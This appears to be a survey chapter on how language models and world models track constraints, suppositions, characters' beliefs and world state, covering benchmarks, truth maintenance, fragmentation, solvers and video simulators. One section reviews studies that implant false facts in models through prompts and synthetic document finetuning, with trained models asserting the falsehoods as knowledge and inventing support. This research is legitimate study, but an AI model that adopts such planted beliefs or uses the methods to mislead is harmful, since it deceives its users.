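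DriftBench, a different benchmark with almost the same name, can help separate forgetting constraints from failing to follow them. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a model writes a proposal over several turns and must then restate the original constraints. The benchmark counts the cases where the model restates them accurately but its proposal breaks at least one.

Between the first and tenth turns of DRIFT-Bench, accuracy fell from 93 to 40 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 72 to 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A fixed risk of error for each new constraint explains most of the decline in both models, although Kawada argues that the fall for gpt-oss-120b is too steep for this. If the constraints from each turn independently had the same chance of being right in the final answer as those from the first turn, accuracy at the tenth turn would be 0.93¹⁰, or 48 per cent, for gpt-oss-120b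 and 4 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

### Training and testing agents in simulation

An inaccurate simulator can change the ranking of agents as well as their scores. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66 per cent of tasks in the real SciWorld environment and GPT-4-turbo completed 37 per cent. In the simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude scored 46 per cent and GPT-4-turbo 50 per cent, so a developer who relied on the simulator would have chosen the worse agent. Replaying the actions from the simulator in the real environment restored the correct order, with 58 per cent for Claude and 37 per cent for GPT-4-turbo. Because Claude scored higher on replay than in the simulator, the simulator must have rejected some action sequences that worked.

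A simulator can also help an agent avoid mistakes that it cannot undo. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18 to 33 per cent, but with up to 50 it was only 26 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks push an agent into unfamiliar situations. Another possible reason is that every extra check is another chance for the simulator to wrongly predict success. GPT-4o, however, did best with up to 50 checks.

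Training in simulation can produce real improvements even when the simulator is imperfect. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used its larger model to train agents, then tested them in real software. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of tasks across 32 applications, training without detailed instructions for the simulator slightly lowered an agent's score, from 32.4 to 31.5. Training with instructions that described each environment's hidden state and how the simulator should respond at each turn raised the score to 36.1. On another benchmark, MCPMark, the score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 without the instructions and to 33.8 with them. The researchers attribute the difference to better information about the state. But the instructions also told the simulator to introduce faults, such as occasional errors and incomplete results, so practice with faults may account for part of the gain.

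The quality of the simulator matters too. In a separate experiment, an agent trained in environments simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld improved from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, a test of everyday digital tasks. An agent trained with the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator scored 47.8.

The simulated world does not always have to match the real one. The researchers also trained a search agent entirely in fictional worlds, each built around a database of several hundred invented but mutually consistent records. On WideSearch, which tests searches of the real web, its score rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A similar agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early part of training. The agent was learning how to search, which worked in much the same way in the fictional worlds as on the real web. The fictional search results also omitted full answers, so the agent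 learned to open more pages, which probably contributed to its higher score.

Developers who have access to the real environment can check a simulator by replaying a sample of runs. Without that access, the situation Trace2Env is designed for, they can set aside some recorded runs and compare the simulator's responses with the recorded ones. But recordings contain only actions that someone has tried, and a planner or an agent in training may find a false transition by taking an action that appears in none of them.

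## Keeping suppositions, stories and beliefs apart from learned facts

A planner that works out what would happen if Ana left the key behind has to reason from a false claim and later drop it. Following a story is similar, because a character may be wrong about where the key is, and the story's world may have different laws. A system can hold that the box is empty, that Ben believes it isn't, and that some third claim is only a supposition, without contradicting itself, as long as it keeps track of the context each claim belongs to. If it loses track, a claim can end up in the wrong context, as when the brass key from Ana's story appeared in Ben's.

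### Labels that record assumptions

A truth maintenance system is a program that records which statements a reasoning program accepts, and why. Early versions kept a single set of accepted statements, which had to be free of contradictions. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, needed something more flexible for software that finds faults in electronic circuits. Such software assumes that each component works and predicts how the circuit will behave. Clashes between predictions show which assumptions to doubt, so the software has to hold contradictory predictions at the same time. De Kleer's system does this by attaching to each statement the sets of assumptions that support it. It uses these terms:

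- An assumption is a decision to take something as true.
- A justification, written x₁, x₂, … ⇒ n, records that statement n follows from the statements x₁, x₂ and so on.
- An environment is a set of assumptions. Statement n holds in environment E if n follows from E together with all the justifications.
- A nogood is an environment from which a contradiction follows.
- The label of n is a list of environments in which n holds.

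n's label must meet four conditions. Every environment on it must be consistent, and n must follow from each one. Any other consistent environment in which n holds must contain one of those listed, and no listed environment may contain another. To find out whether n holds under a set of assumptions, the system only has to check whether that set contains an environment on n's label.

Suppose a narrator says a box is empty, Ben believes it contains a ring, and a planner considers what would happen if someone threw the box into the river. Let N be the assumption that the narrator is right about the contents, B the assumption that Ben is right, and S the supposition that someone throws the box into the river.

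| Statement | Follows from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The box is empty | N | {N} |
| The box contains a ring | B | {B} |
| The box is in the river | S | {S} |
| The ring is in the river | The two statements above | {B, S} |

The first two statements cannot both be true, so the system records {N, B} as a nogood. This rules out two of the eight possible sets of assumptions, {N, B} and {N, B, S}, and leaves the other six usable. Under {B, S}, the ring is in the river. Under {N, S}, the box is in the river, but nothing follows about a ring. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, but here it affects only conclusions that depend on both N and B.

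If the narrator then reports that the box really has gone into the river, and the programmer files this report under N as well, the third statement's label becomes {S}, {N}. The system works out the fourth label by combining one environment from each premise, which gives {B, S} and {B, N}, and discards {B, N} as a nogood. Without the supposition, Ben's view of the world therefore does not imply that his ring is in the river, even if he watched the box sink. The programmer can fix this by filing the report under a separate assumption, R, that the narrator is right about the river. The fourth label is then {B, S}, {B, R}, so Ben's view can include the sunken box without including its emptiness.

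A system should keep two claims apart when they depend on assumptions that cannot hold together. If the assumptions are compatible, keeping the claims apart is a mistake when it blocks a conclusion that follows from both. De Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system cannot choose the assumptions itself, and he warns that choosing them can be difficult. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets of assumptions, called environments, but he considered the method practical even for n = 1,000, because one small contradictory set, called a nogood, rules out every larger set that contains it.

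An ordinary language model has no labels that separate suppositions, stories and beliefs from facts. Phrases like "suppose that" and "Ben thinks" mark these contexts in the text, and the model has to learn from its training how much of the text each one covers.

### Beliefs in fragments

People also hold incompatible beliefs, usually without any record of which beliefs depend on which. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis writes that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so if the first two beliefs were true, the directions differed by at least 50 degrees and the third belief was false.

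Lewis did not go on to believe everything, though classical logic would allow it. He explains this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The belief about the street belonged to one fragment, the belief about the railway to another, and the belief that they were parallel to both. On this account, a statement is true according to someone's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment, so two statements can each be true according to a person's beliefs when their conjunction is not. When Lewis finally brought the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

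The fragments kept the contradiction from spreading, but they also hid a mistake. All three beliefs were about the same real street and railway, and no supposition or story separated them, so by the test above this was a failure to connect them.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn the idea into a table that lists what information is available to a person in each kind of situation. In one example, a witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. An access table with one row for line-ups and one for drawings distinguishes this witness from a second one with the two responses swapped. Saying only that the witness believes both descriptions would not, because that would be equally true of the second witness. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo give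 each choice situation its own set of probabilities.

Fragmentation can also leave a fact unavailable for a question it would answer. Elga and Rayo describe a man who can give his neighbour's flat number when he hears her name but cannot recall her name when he hears the number. He has no false belief, though he cannot access the information for the second task.

Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that philosophers' usual talk of fragments does not refer to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo do not claim that the rows of an access table match parts of the brain, but they accept that a table with too many rows would only list a person's responses without explaining them. The rows must therefore be few enough to reveal a pattern. The same requirement matters for language models, because anyone could describe a model's random contradictions as fragments after the fact.

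### Whether a language model has beliefs to fragment

A language model is fragmented, and not just inconsistent, only if it meets several conditions. It must have states that work like beliefs, in that they carry information about the world and guide what the model does. Its answers must be consistent within each kind of situation, and the kind of situation must predict which of two incompatible answers the model will give. The incompatible answers must also belong to a single believer.

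Philosophers dispute whether language models have belief-like states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats internal representations and robust dispositions to act as key requirements for belief. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, objects that a bare language model only predicts the next token. It may encode knowledge, but he considers it misleading to attribute beliefs to something completely passive. If a model has no beliefs, the idea of fragmented beliefs does not apply to it. Shanahan's objection is weaker against a chat assistant or an agent built around the model, because such a system does behave in some way.

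*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes coherence a condition for attributing beliefs. If a model's internal state seemed to represent as true that seven is larger than two, but not that two is smaller than or equal to seven, it would be unclear what the model believed. A model with fragmented beliefs could be coherent within each fragment but not across all of them.

It is also uncertain whether a language model has a single set of beliefs. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small network trained on an artificial encyclopedia whose authors held conflicting beliefs. The network's articles could contradict each other because it imitated different authors, but a single article could still reflect one author's coherent beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly considers the possibility that a language model hosts several minds.

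Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid most of these disputes by testing whether a belief would help predict what a model does. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case, they used 16 prompts, which asked for a probability, ratings of likelihood, or decisions such as whether to accept a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which one number z, between 0 and 1, stands for the language model's degree of belief in that case. For a yes-or-no decision j,

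logit P(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A higher z must therefore make "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance is 50 per cent. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. This is evidence against fragmentation, at least between these prompts, because a model that used one belief when stating a probability and another when betting would be hard to predict from a single number. Weaker models were less predictable. They often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other words. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this effect.

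All 16 prompts concerned the same event and included the same details, so the experiment could not detect fragmentation that appears only when the subject changes. The belief also depended partly on the conversation. When two models reasoned about a case several times, about half the variation in their later probability estimates came from differences in the reasoning they had written. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. From here on, "belief" means only a state or pattern that helps predict a model's answers in this way.

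### Facts in the prompt and facts from training

In a counterfactual task, a model has to reason from a premise that contradicts its training. For example, a user might ask for a bakery's maintenance budget in a world where cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model should use 450 °F throughout the task and return to 350 °F afterwards. In a knowledge conflict, the prompt presents the false temperature as a fact, and the model has to decide whether to accept that temperature.

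Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model takes in such claims, using Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, including the baking temperature. In one condition, they put each fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the one that worked best. Llama then applied the false facts when it wrote code, answered questions about their consequences and made rough numerical estimates. But it often abandoned them when told to answer from first principles, or when a second model argued against them for four turns.

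Slocum and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted to implant lasting beliefs. For a counterfactual task, it is close to ideal, since the model works from the claim while keeping what it learned in training.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also measured whether a model keeps track of where a claim came from. They put a false fact between special tags in the system prompt and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B did so only 9 per cent of the time. When it acted on a false fact, it almost always mentioned the source, and this mention is an informal version of de Kleer's label.

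The researchers then trained the model on documents that treated false facts as true, with each document's fact placed before it in the tags. On facts that had not appeared in training, the rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The trained model's answers presented the claims as its own knowledge, included invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated. Training can therefore largely remove the tendency to tie a claim to its source, at least in small models. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed similar trends.

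Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' activations with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle layers into words. When the tags contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared far more often in the original model than in the trained one, where a false fact looked much like a true one. The comparison is indirect. The original model usually didn't go along with the false facts, so the researchers had it process answers written by the trained model.

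Slocum and colleagues got a different result with a standard truth probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the false facts in Llama's prompts as true, although the model abandoned many of them when challenged. One explanation is that the probe detects what is true in the current context, whereas the challenge reveals what the model would accept without the prompt. If so, a single truth probe cannot show which context a claim belongs to.

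When a user simply asserts a falsehood, a model should usually stick to the fact it learned. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested this with five false claims: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. The study compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. In each conversation, the model first rejected the claim. The researchers then pressed it without offering evidence, for example by getting it to agree that friends trust each other, or that it could not personally verify its sources.

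The researchers found conversations in which models withdrew or suspended judgment on the learned facts. After the appeal to friendship, some versions of Gemini and DeepSeek accepted that Barcelona was the capital. Some newer models held out longer and resisted arguments that had worked on their predecessors. The researchers were looking for any approach that worked, so the result shows such failures are possible but not how common they are. It also does not show that the models' stored knowledge changed, since a model may give way to a user in one conversation and answer correctly in the next.

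Sokol and colleagues also describe earlier work by Tighidet and colleagues, who could tell from a model's activations whether it was relying on its prompt or its training. The choice between the two was inconsistent, so a model can have both answers available without a reliable rule for choosing one.

### What a character believes

Ben's belief about the ring is harder to handle than a supposition, because it has to persist alongside the facts and change only when Ben learns something. If Ana takes the ring from the box while Ben is out of the room, the model must update the box's contents but not Ben's belief about them. If Ben watches her take it, the model must update both.

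There is evidence that language models represent the difference. According to Sokol and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found that simple probes can read from a model's activations what it attributes to different characters in a story. Prakash and colleagues, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), studied how a model uses such information. In their short stories, two characters change the state of two objects, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model links each character, object and state through markers of the order in which they appeared. When asked what one character believes, the model looks back for the matching marker and retrieves the state linked to it. With an added statement that one character can see the other, the model uses a further lookback to retrieve what the observed character did.

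This resembles retrieval on demand in the boxes task, with the character's name as part of the address. It is also somewhat like a label, because a state remains tied to the person who knows about it. But a marker for who did what is simpler than a full set of assumptions. A model that handles two characters and two objects may not handle cases where Ben believes that Ana believes the box is empty, or where he learns about the theft from someone who is lying.

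### Traits, settings and contradictory stories

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested whether models detect when a story contradicts itself. They used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from earlier research on human readers. The stories in each pair are nearly identical and share a critical sentence, such as "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries". Mary never worries about her diet in the coherent version, but has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the incoherent one.

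The researchers trained probes to distinguish the two versions from a model's activations at the end of either the critical sentence or the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence. A third version of each story explains away the conflict. In Mary's case, her friend Joan had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The table gives the accuracy of each method, where 0.5 is chance.

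| Model | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at end of story | Model's own rating | Probe, incoherent or explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

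Probes of the activations distinguished the versions well at the critical sentence, but the models' ratings reflected the difference only to a limited extent. On a scale of 1 to 7, Llama 3.1 70B gave coherent stories an average of 6.47 and incoherent ones 4.61, while Qwen2.5 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61. The last two models in the table reason in writing before they answer, which did not reliably help. Qwen3 8B, for example, described it as odd that a character who goes for walks also does other exercise. The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers applied them at the critical sentence, whereas a model rating a story has to find the conflict itself.

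The last column is the most relevant to keeping contexts separate. In the explained version, "Mary is a vegetarian" is only Joan's mistaken belief, so the cheeseburger order contradicts nothing. The probes could barely distinguish this version from the incoherent one. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the activations may reflect surprise instead of contradiction. If so, the probes should have distinguished the explained version from the coherent one, in which the order is no surprise, but their accuracy there was also close to chance, between 0.43 and 0.54. Neither explanation fits both results, and with about 50 stories in each comparison, differences of several percentage points could be due to chance.

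The models were more sensitive to violations of a story's setting, such as rain in the desert, than to violations of a character's stated trait, such as Mary's diet. A model can recognize a setting violation from general knowledge, but it has to get the trait from the story. This suggests that the models rely more on learned facts than on facts the story establishes, which would be a serious weakness in a fantasy world where it rains in every desert. The evidence is limited, since only ten pairs involved settings and 15 involved traits. Human readers spent about the same time on the critical sentences of both kinds, but this comparison did not test whether contradictions slowed them equally.

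All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Lost in Stories*, the long-story benchmark described earlier, detected very few errors in GPT-5's stories. But writing a consistent story may be easier than finding a flaw in someone else's, because a writer can avoid situations that are hard to track.

Some published stories contradict themselves. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Watson's war wound is sometimes in his shoulder and sometimes in his leg. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, compares two ways of deciding what is true in such a story, both of which start by dividing it into consistent fragments. Under the method of intersection, a statement is true in the story if it is true in every fragment. The result is always consistent, but it leaves out where Watson was wounded. Under the method of union, which Lewis came to prefer, a statement is true in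 the story if it is true in at least one fragment. It is then true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not that he was wounded in both. A system that answers questions about the books can use the union, but one that continues the story has to choose a fragment when it writes something that depends on the wound's location, such as Watson limping.

### False facts added by training

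A fact added by training has no phrase like "suppose that" to limit where it applies. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated news articles, textbook passages and other texts that all treat a false claim as true. For each claim, they used 40,000 such documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. They compared the result with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly.

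The direct edits often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact but left related ones unchanged. Training on the documents worked much better. Models then used the false facts in related tasks and defended them in debate. A model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

How well a belief held up depended on its plausibility. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to technical errors, such as a false account of how Roman concrete repairs itself, and obvious falsehoods like the law of gravity. Beliefs in obvious falsehoods were the most fragile. An access table for the gravity model would include these two rows:

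| Situation | Law of gravity available |
|---|---|
| Solving a physics problem | Inverse cube (false) |
| Finding the error in a text that states the inverse-cube law | Inverse square (true) |

This is close to what Elga and Rayo mean by fragmentation, since the task predicts which of two incompatible laws the model will use. The hint in the request to find an error is not enough to explain the result, because models trained on more plausible falsehoods usually missed the error when given the same kind of request. The gravity model seems to have kept the true law, but physics problems no longer elicited it. This separation is a failure because both answers concern real gravity. The same two answers would be correct if the physics problem had begun with "suppose".

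More reasoning did not generally help a model find such conflicts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. Its answers rarely changed. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

The researchers tested whether the activations still marked the implanted facts as different by putting 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and training a probe to pick out the false ones. The probe detected most of them, but it missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A difference that a probe can detect need not mean disbelief, because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

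Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones in general. They tested this with 24 real examples and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and made-up names like "orrenite". The model trained on thousands of false facts, each in its tags, kept most of this ability. The tags may have given it a context to associate with the false claims, but its training also included true facts and ordinary instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

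## Enforcing consistency with explicit records, programs and solvers

De Kleer's truth maintenance system keeps incompatible claims apart because an ordinary program tracks them. Researchers have since attached similar programs to learned models. These designs differ mainly in where they keep the world state, which determines what they can guarantee.

| Location of the state | Guarantee |
|---|---|
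| A list of the model's own answers | The answers left after correction obey the rules left after correction |
| Variables in a running program | Every change to the state follows a written rule |
| Stored video frames or a 3D map | The record of what the camera saw does not fade |

None of these guarantees makes the record true, or makes the model's output match it.

### Choosing which answer to give up

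Suppose a language model outputs that Ana's box is locked, with a confidence of 0.9, and, in answer to a separate question, that it is open, with a confidence of 0.6. The rule that a locked box is not open has a weight of 1. A constraint solver, a program that looks for the best way to satisfy a set of rules, can choose which answer to reject by finding the lowest total penalty. The penalty for rejecting an answer is the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the rule's weight.

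| "The box is locked" | "The box is open" | Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | broken | 1.0 |
| keep | reject | holds | 0.6 |
| reject | keep | holds | 0.9 |
| reject | reject | holds | 1.5 |

The cheapest revision rejects "open". If the rule's weight were only 0.5, it would be cheaper to keep both answers and break the rule. With many statements and rules, the solver minimizes

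Σ (confidence in each rejected answer) + Σ (weight of each broken rule).

This is a weighted MaxSAT problem, and an exact solver guarantees that no other combination costs less.

*BeliefBank* (2021) gives a language model a lasting memory of its answers. An early draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes a version that leaves the model unchanged. A solver flips stored answers that clash badly with others, and a second mechanism asks the model those questions again with related answers in the prompt. People had to write the rules that determine which answers clash by hand.

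*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2023) removed this requirement with REFLEX, a system that gets its rules from the model. For a multiple-choice question, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and asks the model for reasons that would imply it. It then asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the inference from it holds, and requests further reasons that would imply each reason. It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true. The resulting graph has more than 350 nodes on average, and a solver finds the revision of the whole graph with the lowest total penalty.

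In one case, the model accepted that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, with more confidence about spiders, but it had also accepted that spiders do not. The solver rejected the false statement about spiders, which left giraffes as the answer.

The table shows results for T5-11B, a language model that is weak by current standards. Consistency here means how often the system accepts a rule's conclusion when it accepts the rule's premises.

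| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX removed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the violations, but accuracy hardly changed. The largest change, on OBQA, was about five questions out of 500. Some violations remain because the solver leaves a rule broken when doing so gives the lowest total penalty. REFLEX then deletes the broken rules, so the final graph is fully consistent partly because it contains fewer rules. Deleting a rule is an improvement when the rule was bad.

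Accuracy stayed flat because the solver relies on the model's confidence, which can be high even when an answer is wrong. Asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, the model correctly rejected river deltas. But it also gave high confidence to two false statements, that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. The solver made the three answers consistent by changing the correct one.

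The same thing can happen to Ana's box. Suppose the box really is locked, but the model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to the false answer that Ana has turned the key. A second rule, also with a weight of 1, says that a box is not locked once someone has turned the key in it. To keep "locked", the solver would now have to reject both other answers, for a total penalty of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The penalty for rejecting "locked" is only 0.9. The solver therefore rejects the one true answer and keeps two false ones, with no visible sign of error in the result.

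A solver also cannot use a rule it has not been given. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found that a necessary rule was missing in about 30 per cent of them. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung, because the graph had no rule that one lung is enough.

In a simulated world, a solver must also account for time. Ana's box is locked at moment 2 and unlocked at moment 3, so a solver that ignored the moments would reject one of two true statements. REFLEX was designed for general knowledge, which seldom changes. It builds a new graph for each question, so its answers to two questions can still conflict. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across questions, but a single question already takes hundreds of extra queries to the model.

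### Letting a program decide what happens

A program can also check each event before it enters the story. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues built a story generator that works this way. They called it a dual-system approach, after the psychological distinction between fast intuition and slow deliberation. A language model proposes a sentence, and a small symbolic model of the story's world accepts or rejects it. If Ana is in the kitchen, a sentence in which she lifts the box in the study fails the check, and the language model has to propose another. The check covers only the facts the system extracts from each sentence, so it misses contradictions about anything else.

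In later systems, the language model writes the transition rules as code. WorldCoder is an agent that writes a program to explain what it has observed and revises the program as it learns more. PoE-World combines many small programs, each describing one regularity in the environment's behavior. Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues had a language model write the rules of games as code so that a conventional search program could use them to plan moves. In *Code World Model* (2026), code determines what happens and which outcomes matter later, and a video model generates the appearance of those outcomes.

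*State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of such a system. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, first turns a description of the world into a list of variables and rules. The rules then stay fixed. The paper's example is a locked chest, and Ana's box works the same way. Suppose Ana tries to open the box without the key.

| Stage | What happens |
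|---|---|
| Proposal | The user selects the action "open the box" |
| Check | The program reads that Ana has no key and applies the rule for that case: the box stays locked |
| Provisional update | The program records the result and adjusts a rough 3D scene made of labelled blocks |
| Instruction | The program writes a text that specifies the action, the reaction and how the clip must end |
| Rendering | A video model generates a clip from the text, a preview of the rough scene and the last frame of the previous clip |
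| Final update | A model that can interpret video lists the visible changes, and the program accepts those that fit the rules |

If the clip shows the lid opening anyway, the program logs a rendering error and the box stays locked in its record. On the next turn, Ana still cannot take out the contents, although the user has just seen the box open. The system's output as a whole is therefore inconsistent, even though the program's state is consistent. The error may also persist on screen, because the next clip normally starts from the last frame of the faulty one.

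To test such systems, Zhang and colleagues made 50 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair share a first frame and an action but differ in a hidden value, so the clips must end differently. The researchers gave 11 video models the rule and the hidden value as text. The best model got both endings right in only 32 per cent of pairs.

MiniMax-H3, one of the two models with this score, produced the right ending in 66 of its 100 clips. It got both clips right in 16 of the 50 pairs and exactly one right in each of the other 34. In those 34 pairs, the two clips ended the same way, so the hidden value seems not to have affected the ending about two-thirds of the time.

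When the researchers also stated the required ending, MiniMax-H3 got both endings right in 64 per cent of pairs. The full system raised this to 92 per cent without changing the video model's weights. More than half of the gain therefore came from telling the model how the clip should end. The model could draw most of the outcomes but was poor at working out which one the rule required. The rest of the gain probably came from more detailed instructions, because the full system gave the model only text and the first frame in this test.

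A stricter measure also fails a pair if the wrong outcome appears at any point in either clip. On this measure, MiniMax-H3 scored 4 per cent when told the ending and 90 per cent with the full system. These scores cover single turns. Zhang and colleagues also show episodes of 11 to 29 turns, but only as demonstrations.

In *Programmable World Model*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) divide the work in a similar way, with a video model they trained for the purpose. Each person or object is a box in 3D space with facts attached, such as health or which side a character is on. A small engine applies the rules, including to characters outside the camera's view, and then projects the boxes into the picture to mark where the video model should draw everything.

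In 50 combat scenes, the number of living characters on screen matched the engine's count in 94 per cent of sampled frames, compared with 41 per cent for LingBot-World-V2 and 32 per cent for YUME, two other interactive video models. A dead character was visible after 98 per cent of deaths, compared with 8 per cent for LingBot-World-V2 and 58 per cent for YUME. But the other two models were given each death only as a change in their text prompt, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of an explicit state from that of showing a model where to draw things. The measure of deaths is also lenient because it does not check whether the right character died.

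### Rules, gaps and rendering errors

A written record is only as reliable as whatever updates it. Huang and colleagues point out that some systems keep explicit variables but have a neural network predict each new value, so errors can still build up over a long run. An engine that applies fixed rules avoids this if the rules are right.

The engine in the *World Agent* benchmark checks that each requested change is well formed but not that it makes sense, so it does not detect when a model skips a necessary event, such as the courier handing over the card. In *World Agent*'s test of DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, switching to a different agent framework made little difference to such failures. The model's score for required events rose from 0.744 to 0.747, and its score for the relations between them rose from 0.580 to 0.584.

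Writing the rules is also difficult for language models. At the benchmark's middle difficulty level, the models have to define what the objects in the world can do. Six of the eight models met fewer than 35 per cent of the requirements for this task, and the best met 51 per cent. The coding agents in the video systems had an easier task because their worlds are small and someone can inspect the rules before the simulation starts.

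A program also has no record of facts that its schema, the list of variables it keeps, leaves out. If the schema for Ana's story has no variable for the contents of the box, the video model has to make them up when the box opens, and it may generate different contents the next time. *World Agent* gives the example of a game in which a player tries to climb a gate and nothing happens, because the designers did not foresee the attempt.

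Each added variable gives the program more to compute. Huang and colleagues leave out body posture, texture and the way things bend, because a program that tracked them would have to work out every movement of a falling character instead of just recording that the character fell. The video model fills in these details. However, if a character's limp matters later in the story, it needs its own variable.

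A model's output can depart even from a complete record, much as the models in Kawada's experiment gave answers that broke constraints on their own ledger. To measure this gap for video, *PROWBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded 170 scenes in a program that logs every event, then asked video models to draw them. In five-second clips with a checked first frame, the best model, LingBot 2.0, showed an average of 73 per cent of the events correctly. It received the camera's path but not the positions of people and objects, and it often put the events in the wrong place.

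Thirty-second recordings were harder. The researchers compared where a returning person or object appeared in the picture with where it should have been, dividing the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and an outline shifted sideways by half its width scores about 0.33. The five systems tested averaged between 0.05 and 0.13. But their cameras pointed 23 to 42 degrees away from the prescribed direction on average, which moves everything in the picture. Some returning objects may therefore have been in the right place in the simulated world.

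### Remembering where the camera has been

Most video systems with a memory store what the camera has seen and look it up by location, without using any rules. WorldMem, which simulates Minecraft, stores past frames and retrieves those that are recent or whose field of view overlaps with the current one. *WorldCam* (2026) adds up past movements to find the camera's position, then uses that position to look up stored frames.

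VMem attaches past views to surfels, small patches of surface in 3D space. When the camera turns towards a wall, the system finds the wall's patches and retrieves the frames that showed them. Other systems build a 3D map, for example as a cloud of coloured points, and project it into each new view.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes how some video models use recurrent layers like those in Mamba, which fold the whole history into a state of fixed size. This state-space memory stores neither frames nor a map. Wang and colleagues note that memory held inside a network may fade over a long run, whereas a 3D map persists.

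A stored map works well for a room in which nothing moves, because an old view of a wall is still correct. But even perfect retrieval cannot supply a change that no camera recorded, such as a candle getting shorter while out of view. For that, the system needs a transition rule, written or learned, that specifies how fast candles burn. The lack of such a rule is probably partly why VMem returned objects unchanged in STEVO-Bench.

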